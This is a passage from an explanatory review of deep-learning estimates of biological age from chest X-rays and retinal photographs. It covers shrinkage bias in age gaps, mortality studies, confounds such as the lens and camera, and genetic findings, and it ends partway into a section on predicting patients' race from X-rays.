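Raghu, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs*, working with Lu, then built CXR-Age, which gives its result in years. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Estimates Biological Age, Predicts Mortality From a Chest X-ray* describes two stages of training. The team first trained the network to estimate true age and then retrained it on a quarter of the X-rayed participants in PLCO. According to a later Japanese paper by Ieki, Ito and colleagues (2022), *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*, the target in the second stage was

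target = true age + (expected age at death − actual age at death).

A man X-rayed at 65 who died at 78, when he could have expected to reach 85, would have a target of 72.

In the other 40,967 PLCO participants, the death rate was 2.26 times as high for each additional five years of CXR-Age and 1.77 times as high for each additional five years of true age. In 5,414 NLST participants, the ratios were 1.82 and 1.49.

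These comparisons overstate CXR-Age's advantage over true age if its estimates are less spread out than true ages, because a five-year difference in CXR-Age then covers more of the population's range. True ages in PLCO had a standard deviation of 5.4 years. If the standard deviation of CXR-Age was about 3.8 years, a person one standard deviation above average would have the same excess risk on either measure. Better evidence is that adding CXR-Age to a model that already contained true age, risk factors and X-ray findings significantly improved its predictions of death in both trials.

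CXR-Age also predicted deaths outside the United States. In 2024 Lee and colleagues applied it to more than 36,000 South Koreans who had an X-ray at a health check-up. *CXR-Age algorithm validated in large cohort of Asian individuals*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 1,250 of them (3.4%) died over a median follow-up of 11 years. CXR-Age predicted those deaths even after accounting for true age and known risk factors.

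### Why estimates shrink towards the average

Age gaps have a statistical bias that is easy to mistake for biology. When an image leaves some doubt about a person's age, the estimate with the smallest expected error lies between the age the image suggests and the average age of the training group. Estimates are therefore too low on average for old people and too high for young people.

Let A be true age, E the estimated age and m the average age. Then, on average,

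E = m + b(A − m), so the gap E − A = −(1 − b)(A − m),

where b is the slope. If the slope is 0.8 and the average age is 60, the average estimate for 75-year-olds is 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72. A typical 75-year-old has a gap of −3 years, and a typical 45-year-old has a gap of +3, although neither is ageing unusually fast or slowly.

Better training does not remove the bias unless the estimates become perfect. For a well-calibrated network, the error A − E is unrelated to the estimate E. The covariance of E and A then equals the variance of E, and the slope is

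b = variance of E / variance of A = R².

A network that accounts for 80% of the variation in age will therefore have a slope of 0.8.

Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, applied CXR-Age to 1,269 patients in Munich before heart procedures, mainly on valves. Patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter looked 5.9 years younger than their true age on average, and the other patients looked 2.2 years older. But the catheter patients had a mean age of 80.2 and the others 65.4. The correlation and standard deviations in the paper imply that estimated age rises by only 0.77 × 7.5/12.7, or about 0.45, years for each year of true age. This shrinkage alone would give mean estimates of 74.3 and 67.5 years for the two groups. The observed means were 74.2 and 67.6, so the contrast needs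 no biological explanation.

The same bias affects another Munich result. Major complications occurred in 17.3% of patients whose gap exceeded ten years, compared with 9.2% of those whose gap was within five years of zero. Because of shrinkage, large positive gaps will be concentrated among younger patients, few of whom had the catheter procedure. Complications were rarer after that procedure, occurring in 21 of 518 patients compared with 88 of the other 751. The mix of procedures could therefore explain much of the difference between the gap groups.

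The usual correction is to fit a straight line to estimated age against true age in a reference group and measure each person's distance from the line:

corrected gap = E − (a + bA),

where a is the line's intercept. In the example with a slope of 0.8, a 75-year-old with an estimate of 76 has a raw gap of +1 and a corrected gap of +4. Chandra and colleagues corrected CXR-Age in this way, with sex as a second variable in the line.

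Including true age in the survival model has the same effect. If the logarithm of the death rate is β₁A + β₂(E − A), it also equals (β₁ − β₂)A + β₂E. The coefficient β₂ is the same whether researchers enter the raw gap, the corrected gap or the estimate itself. They can therefore leave the gap uncorrected if they adjust for true age and risk rises with age roughly as the model assumes.

That equivalence does not hold when researchers group people by a fixed cut-off. A raw gap of five years may be common at 45 but rare at 75, so a group defined by it includes people with different corrected gaps. A straight line may also fit poorly at the youngest and oldest ages. *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing* (Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) reported an average error at an outside hospital of 3.0 years overall but 7.9 years in people aged 81 to 100.

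The corrected gap also depends on the reference group. If researchers fit the line to heart failure patients, the average corrected gap in those patients is zero by construction and cannot show whether heart failure makes people look old. If they fit it to healthy people at another hospital, differences in equipment also affect the gap. Some studies of biological age add true age back to the corrected gap and call the sum a "corrected age". Because this sum contains true age, its close correlation with true age is not evidence of accuracy.

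### Age gaps in patients and at check-ups

Ieki and colleagues trained a network to predict true age, using 102,029 X-rays from the NIH collection. Its average error was 3.67 years on other NIH images and 4.95 years on 245 images from a Japanese collection. Seven experienced doctors also estimated ages from the Japanese images, and the average of their guesses was off by 10.06 years.

The researchers then applied the network to 1,562 people admitted to a Tokyo hospital with heart failure. Estimated age had a correlation of 0.77 with true age, but the intraclass correlation, which measures exact agreement, was 0.26. A constant offset in the estimates lowers the second figure but not the first, so the network ranked the patients by age fairly well but gave many of them the wrong age. Shrinkage toward the ages in the NIH collection is a likely cause, since the median age was 49 in that collection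 and 78 in the Tokyo patients.

The gap still predicted who would die or return to hospital with heart failure after adjustment for true age, sex, body mass index, the heart's pumping strength and three blood measures. It also predicted death in 3,586 heart patients in intensive care in Boston.

Mitsuyama and colleagues trained their network on X-rays from Japanese health check-ups, excluding everyone with a registered disease so that it would learn what healthy ageing looks like. They then tested whether the gap between estimated and actual age was associated with existing disease, rather than death, in 34,197 patients at two other hospitals.

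With true age and other chronic diseases held constant, each additional year of gap raised the odds of interstitial lung disease (scarring and inflammation of the lungs) by 8%. At that rate, a ten-year gap would more than double the odds. The increase per year was 5% for chronic obstructive lung disease, chronic kidney failure and liver cirrhosis, 4% for high blood pressure and 3% for osteoporosis. Everyone in the analysis had some disease, so each figure compares patients with one condition to patients with others.

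Heart failure and pneumonia did not raise the gap. Mitsuyama and colleagues concluded that the network detects slow, chronic change and is largely unaffected by acute illness, as a measure of ageing should be. Another possible reason is that the study included only X-rays of patients standing up, which left out anyone too ill to stand.

AuntMinnie's *AI aging estimates based on chest x-rays linked to mortality* (2026) describes the largest study, in which Chang, Kim and colleagues trained a network called AgeNet to estimate true age from X-rays of people without symptoms, then tested it on 421,894 Korean adults who came for check-ups. The table compares AgeNet's results with those of the other age gap studies that recorded deaths. All the ratios are adjusted for true age and other risk factors.

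| Study | People | Outcome | Comparison | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ieki and colleagues | 1,562 heart failure patients, Tokyo | Death or readmission | Each additional year of gap | 1.019 |
| Ieki and colleagues | 3,586 intensive-care heart patients, Boston | Death | Each additional year of gap | 1.017 |
| AgeNet, as reported by AuntMinnie | 421,894 adults at check-ups, Korea | Death | Gap of 5 years or more | 1.26 in men, 1.52 in women |
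| Chang and colleagues | 257,004 adults, Korea | Death | Gap of half a year or more | 1.28 in men, 1.28 in women |

For the heart failure patients, a ten-year gap corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. The effects are real but small compared with that of true age, which had a ratio of 1.042 per additional year in the same model.

The researchers also used AgeNet to calculate how many years the estimate rose per calendar year in 179,667 people with at least three X-rays. Men whose estimates rose by 1.5 years or more per calendar year had 1.51 times the death rate of men whose estimates rose at a normal pace. For women, the ratio was 1.71. Repeated images remove some alternative explanations, because a person's build or a fixed bias in the estimate cancels out. Shrinkage does not cancel entirely, since with a slope of 0.8 an average person would appear to age by only 0.8 years per year. A new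 machine at the clinic or a new disease could also produce a sudden rise.

### What the networks respond to

The heatmaps from these studies agree with each other more than the heatmaps for predicting sex from retinal images do. Most highlight the upper part of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, where the aorta forms an arch. The aorta stiffens, twists and collects calcium with age. Ieki and colleagues also found bright areas over the breastbone, collarbones and shoulders. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex in Healthy Adult Chest Radiographs* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) lists the spine, first ribs, aortic arch, heart, rib cage and soft tissue. Their network estimated age in healthy adults with an average error of 2.1 years.

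These features were already familiar to doctors, unlike the signs of sex in a retina. Radiologists know that the aorta and bones change with age, but they cannot combine such signs as precisely as a network can. As with the optic disc, the heatmaps do not show which property of the aortic arch the network used.

Networks trained to predict survival can also use features that have little to do with ageing. For one man whom CXR-Risk placed in the highest-risk group, the heatmap covered the aorta and mediastinum, where wires from past chest surgery were visible. Heatmaps for other people highlighted an enlarged heart with fluid in the lungs, or the outline of a breast and waist, which would indicate sex and body build.

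Chandra and colleagues examined the 100 X-rays with the highest corrected gap in CXR-Age and the 100 with the lowest, from a cohort of 2,097 people. The X-rays with low gaps tended to show clear lungs, and radiologists had generally read them as normal. Those with high gaps showed scarring or patches in the lungs, fluid around them, larger hearts, pacemakers and traces of surgery. In some cases the researchers found nothing that explained a high gap.

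Ieki and colleagues estimated that, at the same true age, an X-ray labelled with lung fibrosis looked 1.41 years older and one labelled with fluid around the lungs looked 0.81 years older. Among the heart failure patients, an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation or flutter) added 1.22 years to the estimated age, while taller and heavier patients looked younger. The effect of weight is a reason not to equate a low estimate with good health, since weight loss can accompany severe heart failure.

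### Volunteers and hospital patients

How and why an X-ray was taken is less likely to confound results in the screening trials than in hospital data. PLCO and NLST X-rayed their volunteers on a schedule, whether or not they felt ill, and used the standing PA view, so neither the decision to take an X-ray nor the choice of view could indicate who was sick.

Some confounding by site remains possible. PLCO recruited at ten sites, and if death rates differed between them, a network could gain accuracy by recognising the site, as in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues. Lu and colleagues do not list site among their adjustments. They did compare repeat X-rays of 573 people, usually taken because the original was overexposed or had cut off part of the lung, and the two scores agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.89). Exposure and positioning evidently had little effect, but the repeats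 came from the same site, so they cannot rule out an effect of site.

The results in NLST are more reassuring. According to *CXR Age*, the developers' notes to their code, the PLCO images were scanned from film, and many were rotated by 90 degrees or more, while the NLST images came as medical image files. CXR-Age predicted death in both trials, and later in Korea, so marks specific to PLCO's films or scanners cannot account for most of its performance.

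Hospital images are harder to interpret. Patients in intensive care are usually X-rayed in the AP view, which enlarges the heart's shadow, and often have tubes and wires across the chest. If any of these raise the estimated age, the gap will predict death partly because staff X-ray sicker patients differently. Ieki and colleagues adjusted their Boston analysis for age, sex, kidney function, haemoglobin and two heart diagnoses, but not for the view. A ratio of 1.017 per year is small enough for such an effect to matter. They acknowledge that every image was taken for a clinical reason. Mitsuyama and colleagues avoided the problem of view by using only standing PA images.

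Volunteers aren't typical of the people who would receive such a score. In Lu and colleagues' test data, 87% of the PLCO participants and 93% of those in NLST were non-Hispanic white, and all were between 55 and 74. In Chandra and colleagues' more varied cohort, which had a mean age of 51.5, the correlation between CXR-Age and true age was only 0.50.

For the Munich patients, CXR-Age had an AUC of 0.952 for death within 30 days of the catheter procedure. This is far higher than in any screening trial, but it is based on only seven deaths. True age alone had an AUC of 0.880, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Among the other patients, 12 died, and a standard American surgical risk score predicted death better than CXR-Age, with an AUC of 0.949 against 0.874.

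### Ageing or visible disease

If the age estimated from a chest X-ray only summarises visible disease, it should no longer predict death once researchers account for everything a careful reader could find on the image. An estimate that reflects ageing itself should still predict decline in people whose X-rays look normal, and it should correlate with other measures of ageing.

The X-ray measures have remained predictive after the adjustments tried so far. CXR-Risk had an adjusted ratio of 4.8 for the highest-risk group in both trials, even among people with no earlier heart attack, stroke or cancer. Ieki and colleagues added a separate network's rating of how abnormal an X-ray looks, and the age gap still improved their predictions. Neither adjustment is complete. Lu and colleagues' radiologists recorded whether a heart was enlarged, not how large it was, so a heart slightly above average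 size counted as normal. An abnormality score reduces many kinds of disease to one number.

Chandra and colleagues offer the best evidence that CXR-Age reflects something broader than disease in the chest. For each additional year in the corrected CXR-Age gap, people walked 1.1 centimetres per second more slowly, had a grip 0.3 pounds weaker and balanced on one leg for 0.6 seconds less. These are standard signs of frailty, and radiologists don't read them from X-rays. Heart and lung disease, which makes people weaker and slower, could still explain them.

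The same study found no significant association between the gap in CXR-Age and the gap in either epigenetic clock. If all three measured a single rate of ageing, people who looked old on one should tend to look old on the others. The results better fit the narrower view that CXR-Age measures the condition of the heart, lungs, vessels and skeleton, which wear at different rates and for different reasons. Smoking, high blood pressure and inheritance may all contribute to that wear. In the terms used for race and sex, CXR-Age is mostly anatomical signal, much of it the visible result of disease.

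Mitsuyama and colleagues suggest that doctors could use the gap to track whether treatments for ageing work, though they call this speculative. Chandra and colleagues' high-gap X-rays include pacemakers, which could make this measure misleading. A pacemaker can lengthen a patient's life, but if the device itself raises the age estimate, fitting one will make the patient appear to have aged.

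## Age estimated from the retina and what the error means, from 2022

Google's network estimated age from a retinal photograph with an average error of a little over three years. From 2022, several groups argued that this error contains information about health, as others had argued for chest X-rays. Researchers compared the gap between estimated and actual age with later deaths and illnesses, examined photographs of the same people taken at different times, and searched for genetic variants that influence the gap.

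### The age gap and later illness

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2023, online 2022), in *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker for mortality risk*, trained a network on 11,052 UK Biobank participants who reported no earlier illness, so that it would learn how a healthy retina looks at each age. In 35,913 other participants, each additional year in the gap between predicted and actual age was associated with a 2% higher death rate, after adjustment for other risk factors. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.03, so the evidence was weak. The gap had no significant association with deaths from cardiovascular disease or cancer, only with deaths from other causes.

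The risk of death does not seem to rise steadily with the retinal age gap. NZ Optics' *Retinal age gap linked with mortality* reports that people with large gaps had a 49% to 67% higher risk. If the risk rose 2% with each year of gap, a 49% increase would require a gap of 20 years. An earlier version of the study, *Retinal Age as a Predictive Biomarker for Mortality Risk* (2020), found a substantial increase only in people whose gap exceeded 3.71 years.

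Ahadi, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis*, trained a network to estimate age on retinal images from 100,692 EyePACS patients. They tested it on UK Biobank, which had supplied no training images. To see whether the retina adds information to a blood test, they adjusted for phenotypic age, a score that combines true age with nine blood markers that predict death. The gap between retinal age and true age still predicted death, but they did not adjust for smoking. The gap was also associated with chronic obstructive lung disease, which smoking is the main cause of.

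Trofimova and colleagues made the most thorough adjustments, including for smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and income. In UK Biobank, their retinal age gap predicted death and seven kinds of disease, including stroke, dementia and cancer. The hazard ratios ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation of the gap. One standard deviation is roughly four years, so each additional year of gap corresponds to a 1% to 5% increase in risk.

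*Retinal biological age correlates with bone mineral density and fracture risk score* (Peng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used RetiAGE, a network trained on retinal photographs from Korea to estimate the probability that a person is 65 or older. RetiAGE predicted osteoporosis (thinning of the bones) in UK Biobank. Adding it to a screening score for fractures raised the C-index from 0.585 to 0.635. But that score groups people into a few risk levels by age, sex and weight, so RetiAGE may have done little more than restore the detail about age lost in that grouping.

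| Study | People | Age error (years) | Outcome | Hazard ratio | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 35,913 | 3.55 | Death | 1.02 per year | Several risk factors |
| Ahadi and colleagues | up to 55,267 | 3.30 | Death | 1.03 per year | Age, sex, phenotypic age |
| Trofimova and colleagues | up to 71,343 | 2.85 | Death and seven kinds of disease | 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation | Age, sex, height, ethnicity, education, income, deprivation, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, diabetes |
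| Peng and colleagues | 43,938 | none given | Osteoporosis | 1.12 per standard deviation | Age, sex, body mass index, diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking, activity |

All four results come from UK Biobank, so they describe largely the same volunteers photographed with the same model of camera, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also differ on stroke. *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk* reports a 4% higher risk of stroke per year of gap, based on 282 strokes, while Ahadi and colleagues found no significant association in the same cohort.

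### The same people photographed twice

Smoking and diabetes damage the retina and also shorten life, so a correlation between death and the gap between predicted and actual age does not show that the gap measures ageing. Nor does it show how much of the gap is random error, but repeat photographs can. If the gap is noise, a person who looks five years too old at one visit should look about the right age, on average, at the next.

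Ahadi and colleagues studied 1,719 EyePACS patients who had exactly two visits, up to about two years apart. The network estimated an age for each visit, with no information linking the photographs to the same person. Its estimates put the two visits in the right order in 71% of cases, and the average error for the time between them was just under two years. The researchers then paired each first visit with the second visit of a different patient of matching age. The order was right for only 55% of these pairs, and the average error was 3.6 years.

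These errors give a rough idea of how stable the gap is. The error in the estimated time between two visits is the difference between the two gaps. If σ² is the variance of the gap and ρ its correlation between visits, then

variance of the error = 2σ²(1 − ρ) for the same person, and 2σ² for two unrelated people.

If the errors are normally distributed, the average error is proportional to the square root of the variance. Average errors of about 1.9 and 3.6 years therefore give 1 − ρ ≈ (1.9/3.6)² ≈ 0.28, so ρ ≈ 0.7. This means about 70% of the variation in the gap persisted between visits, so most of it was not random noise.

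A gap can persist without fast ageing, because a person's eye colour and eyeball length also stay the same, as does the camera if the patient returns to the same clinic. Faster ageing should make the gap widen, but the study provides little evidence on whether it does, because the estimated change in age had a correlation of only 0.17 with the time that had passed. Ahadi and colleagues conclude that their network can follow ageing over periods of less than a year. This may be true of averages over large groups, but an individual's estimate could easily move by two years in either direction for no biological reason.

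An age estimate from the retina can change by several years depending on whether the photograph is centred on the macula or the optic disc. In *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography*, Heatley, Enbiyaoglu and colleagues (2026) compared 12,230 pairs of photographs, one of each type, taken on the same day. In 95% of pairs, the estimate from the macula-centred photograph was between 10.3 years lower and 8.1 years higher than the estimate from the disc-centred one.

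### What the genetic studies tested

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test one DNA variant at a time to see whether people who carry more copies of it have larger gaps. They test millions of variants, but many are inherited together, so this amounts to about a million independent tests. To avoid false positives, they accept only associations with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

An association between a genetic variant and the retinal age gap is harder to explain away than a correlation between the gap and death. Illness can change both a retina and a lifespan, but neither illness nor a badly focused camera can change the variants a person inherited. If a variant is associated with a larger gap, then that variant, or another one inherited with it, probably affects something in the photograph. The main exception is ancestry, because some variants are more common in certain populations,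 which may also differ in living conditions or attend different clinics.

Ahadi and colleagues therefore limited their study to 45,444 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry and adjusted for age, sex, imaging centre and finer differences in ancestry. Twelve regions of the genome passed the threshold. Common variants together accounted for about 11% of the variation in the gap. The strongest signal came from a stretch of chromosome 2 that contains the genes *SH3YL1*, *ACP1* and *ALKAL2*.

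To follow up *ALKAL2*, the researchers suppressed a related gene, *Alk*, in the nerve cells of fruit flies. Two weeks later they placed the flies in a dark tube, lit one end and counted how many were near the light after a minute. Flies with suppressed *Alk* did better than controls, which makes it plausible that the gene plays a role in the ageing of vision. But the test also depends on how well flies walk, and it cannot show which of the three human genes produces the association.

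Other groups found the same region with different networks. Huang, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic determinants of biological age estimated by deep learning*, used the network of Zhu and colleagues in UK Biobank and trained a separate one on Scottish patients with type 2 diabetes. Of the 14 leading UK Biobank variants they could check in the Scottish patients, seven had an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.01. Trofimova and colleagues found 40 regions in UK Biobank. They could test 29 of the leading variants in the Rotterdam Study and confirmed seven, including the two strongest. Agreement across different networks and groups of patients makes it unlikely that the findings are an artifact of one network or one camera.

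It is less clear what the variants do. The second-strongest signal in Trofimova and colleagues' study is in *OCA2*, a gene for eye pigment. RetiAGE is associated with variants near *HERC2* and *IRF4*, genes best known for influencing eye, hair and skin colour. Peng and colleagues instead emphasise that *IRF4* affects bone cells, and present it as a link between retinal and skeletal ageing. Pigment is a simpler explanation. If the colour of the fundus changes with age, a network will use colour to estimate age, and people born with a certain colour will look too old or too young all their lives. Trofimova and colleagues warn that some of the genetic signal may be unrelated to ageing. They also found that simple measures of colour correlated only weakly with the gap, so pigment is unlikely to explain most of it.

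Short sight is another possible explanation. It stretches the eyeball and changes the look of the fundus, and the genes in Ahadi and colleagues' study overlap with those for refractive error. People with larger gaps in that study did better on a reasoning test and lived in less deprived areas, the opposite of what one would expect if they were ageing faster. Short sight could explain this too, because short-sighted people tend to have had more schooling. But Trofimova and colleagues adjusted their genetic analysis for refraction, and the main signals remained. They also found that a larger gap went with slower reactions and poorer memory.

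Huang and colleagues combined the leading variants into a score for each person. People with high scores had larger gaps and possibly more glaucoma and cataract, but they did not have a higher death rate. This is only weak evidence against the biological reading, because the variants explain only a small part of the gap, and each year of gap raises the death rate by only about 2%. But it means the genetic evidence and the evidence on death may concern different parts of the gap.

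### The lens and the quality of the photograph

A fundus camera photographs the retina through the eye's lens, which yellows with age and may cloud into a cataract. Smoking and diabetes speed up cataract and also shorten life. A network could therefore estimate age from the tint and blur of the lens, and its errors would predict death even if it used no information from the retina. The signal would still be anatomical and a sign of ageing, but it would come from the lens rather than the retina.

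Retinal photographs contain enough information to detect cataract, a clouding of the lens, as Tham, Goh and colleagues (2022) did with a trained network in *Detecting visually significant cataract using retinal photograph-based deep learning*. In *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025) estimated age with an error of 5.1 to 6.2 years from images that showed only the front of the eye. In one of their three kinds of image, the heatmap highlighted the lens. Lenses also vary between people of the same age, which is necessary for them to produce an age gap. *Personalized Lens Correction Improves Quantitative Fundus Autofluorescence Analysis* compared retinal images from before and after lens removal and found that a standard lens correction based on age alone was often far off.

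Researchers have done little to exclude this explanation. In 2020, Kim and colleagues named lens yellowing, cataract and cataract surgery as possible influences on their age estimates, but did not account for the state of the lens. Neither Ahadi and colleagues nor Trofimova and colleagues included a lens measurement in their analyses of death. The nearest substitute was visual acuity, which cataract reduces. Ahadi and colleagues added it in a supplementary analysis.

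Peng and colleagues repeated their osteoporosis analysis after excluding people with major eye diseases, and again after excluding those who had undergone cataract surgery. The hazard ratios were 1.12 and 1.14, almost the same as before. The second test removes people with clear artificial lenses but keeps those with yellowed natural ones, so it does not rule out an effect of the lens. *Age prediction using fundus parameters of normal eyes* describes a stricter selection on the Japanese island of Kumejima, which excluded eyes with cataract as well as eyes that had been operated on. None of the studies of death made a comparable selection.

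Two findings suggest that the lens is not the whole explanation. In Trofimova and colleagues' data, people who had had cataract surgery looked older than their age, although a clear artificial lens should make the retina look younger. But the network may have learned to recognise artificial lenses as a sign of old age. *Deep neural network-estimated age using optical coherence tomography predicts mortality* reports that an age gap from OCT scans, which use infrared light that a yellow lens hardly absorbs, also predicted death in UK participants.

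Poor image quality raises a similar problem, because small pupils, cataract and unsteady fixation become more common with age and illness. Most groups discard bad photographs. In *The Association of Retinal age gap with metabolic syndrome and inflammation*, this reduced the UK Biobank sample from 66,500 people to 46,970. Trofimova and colleagues removed the worst quarter of the images. Filtering leaves differences in quality among the remaining photographs, and it probably excludes sick people more often than healthy ones. Neither Trofimova and colleagues nor Ahadi and colleagues adjusted their survival analyses for a quality score. Ahadi and colleagues did notice that quality differed between first and later visits, and that people photographed later had less time in which a death could be recorded. They used only first visits so that these differences could not improve the network's results.

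### Other cameras and sicker patients

Differences between camera models cannot explain why some UK Biobank participants looked older than others, but they matter when a network is used elsewhere. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) describes a Japanese network that also used a measure of blood sugar. Its error was 2.78 years on its own population, 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes, and 8.63 years in another of 4,992 eyes. The largest error could come from the camera, the patients or both.

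Nearly all the evidence also comes from volunteers, who tend to be healthier than other people. Even the German National Cohort, which invited people at random from population registers, had a response rate of only 15.6%, according to Roa and colleagues. A network trained to estimate age from healthy eyes may give the wrong age for a diseased eye simply because its training data included few like it.

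Heatley and colleagues tested this with 5,895 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital. They used the network from *A cross population study of retinal aging biomarkers* (Yu, 2025), which had an error of 2.79 years in healthy people. At Moorfields, the error was 7.09 years for macula-centred photographs. The difference between predicted and true age (predicted minus true) had a correlation of −0.77 with true age, which indicates that the predictions shrank severely towards the average.

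After adjustment for age and sex, the gap had no significant association with high blood pressure, dementia or major cardiovascular events. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include effects as small as those in UK Biobank, so the two sets of results do not conflict. The gap was associated only with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina itself, and that association was no longer significant when the researchers kept one visit per patient. They caution that a large gap in a hospital patient may partly be the network's error on an eye unlike those it was trained on.

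### Retinal age and chest X-ray age

Chest X-ray age is better supported than retinal age as a predictor of death. CXR-Age predicted deaths in a second American trial and in Korea, while the evidence linking retinal age to death comes mainly from UK Biobank. The AgeNet researchers also found higher death rates in people whose estimated age rose quickly over several X-rays, but none of the retinal studies in the table tested whether a widening gap also predicts death. The effects are similar in size, at about 2% per year of gap in both Zhu and colleagues' volunteers and Ieki and colleagues' heart patients. The retinal studies have better evidence that the gap is a lasting and partly inherited property of the person, which favours an anatomical signal over a confound from how the images were taken. But much of that signal could come from pigment, the lens and the shape of the eyeball, none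 of which shows how fast the rest of the body is ageing.

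## Race predicted from chest X-rays and the proxies ruled out, 2021 to 2022

When a network estimates age from a chest X-ray, radiologists can point to the aorta and bones as likely clues, but they had no similar explanation for race. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but mostly unspoken belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. The study reports no test of whether radiologists could do so, so the belief is based on experience.

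Earlier research gave little reason to think that X-rays reveal a patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues mention a network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify patients' race. Another network could tell American patients' chest X-rays from Chinese patients', but those patients presumably went to different hospitals. The team was puzzled, however, that disease-detecting networks wrongly labeled Black patients as healthy more often, even when they received only the X-ray, which was hard to explain if the image contained no trace of race.

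Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) first posted the results in July, in the preprint *Reading Race*. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in May 2022, with Gichoya as first author. According to Emory University, where Gichoya works, the preprint "sparked a firestorm", and some editors objected to its release before peer review. The team had also published its code so that others could look for anything it had missed.

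### Results in nine collections

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory in Atlanta. Together they hold about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. Black patients make up 4.8% of CheXpert, 16.9% of MIMIC-CXR and 46.8% of the Emory collection.

The team used standard networks and training. For the main results, they took ResNet34, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on X-rays shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels. The network gave each image a score for Asian, Black and White, and each AUC in the table measures how well it separated one group from the other two.

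| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emory | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| CheXpert | Emory | 0.915 | 0.968 | 0.954 |
| Emory | Emory | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
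| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Emory | CheXpert | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

The networks lost little performance when they moved to another hospital, unlike the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues. For Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.982 with local training and 0.955 with training at Stanford. Under the normal model, this corresponds to a proportionally larger drop in the distance between the groups' scores, from about 3.0 standard deviations to 2.4. Roughly four fifths of the separation therefore carried over between hospitals, and the rest may have depended on something local.

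In the other six collections, which covered different parts of the body, the networks only had to separate Black from White patients. On chest CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, the AUC was 0.96 when the team averaged the predictions for all of a person's slices. It was 0.87 on CT scans from Emory and 0.90 on scans from Stanford, although the Stanford set included only 23 Black patients. It was 0.91 for side views of the neck.

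Mammograms gave the lowest figure, 0.81 per examination. The preprint had reported 0.84 in one table and 0.91 in another, so this result is less certain than those for chest X-rays.

Hand X-rays gave an AUC of 0.87, with a wide confidence interval (0.75 to 0.89) because there were only 691 images. The images came from an atlas for judging bone age in children. If the signal in the hands is anatomical, it must arise early in life, not from decades of illness or hard work.

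### The proxy tests

A network might predict race by detecting something else that differs between racial groups, such as weight or heart disease. The team tested such proxies in two ways. They predicted race from the proxy alone to see whether it worked well enough to explain the network's success. They also tested image-based networks on patients who were similar in that respect, because a network that relied on weight, for example, should do little better than guessing among people of the same weight.

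The table shows how well the recorded information predicted race without the image. The last column converts each AUC to d, the distance between the groups' scores in standard deviations.

| Information | Collection | AUC | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Whether staff had recorded a body mass index | CheXpert | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.14 |
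| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | up to 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | up to 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| The chest X-ray itself | All three | about 0.98 | about 2.9 |

Holding body mass index roughly constant made little difference to how well the networks predicted race. When the team divided patients into underweight, normal, overweight and obese groups, the Emory network still had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 within each group. On MIMIC-CXR, the team trained a new network for each weight group and obtained AUCs of 0.89 to 0.98, though some figures are based on very few people, such as the eight Asian cases in the underweight test group.

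Breast density, the share of a breast that is glandular rather than fatty tissue, differed between the groups. In the mammograms used for training, 51% of White women's images and 41% of Black women's fell into the two denser of four categories. This gap is too small to sort individuals, which is why density alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.54. Within each density category, the preprint's image network still reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.84.

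Disease was a more likely proxy, because heart disease and some other conditions are more common among Black Americans. The 14 labels came from radiologists' reports and included "no finding" and "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. The team predicted race from the labels and also trained and tested a network only on images labelled "no finding". Its AUC was 0.949 for Black, 0.941 for White and 0.914 for Asian patients, close to the results of the same design on the whole collection. A network that worked mainly by recognising disease should have done much worse on these images.

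To remove the brightness of dense bone as a clue, Gichoya and colleagues clipped the images, setting every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to that level. Networks trained on the clipped images still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.960 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert. Clipping removes differences among the brightest pixels, but it leaves the outline of the ribs and any bone that was already darker than the limit. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check how much bone remained.

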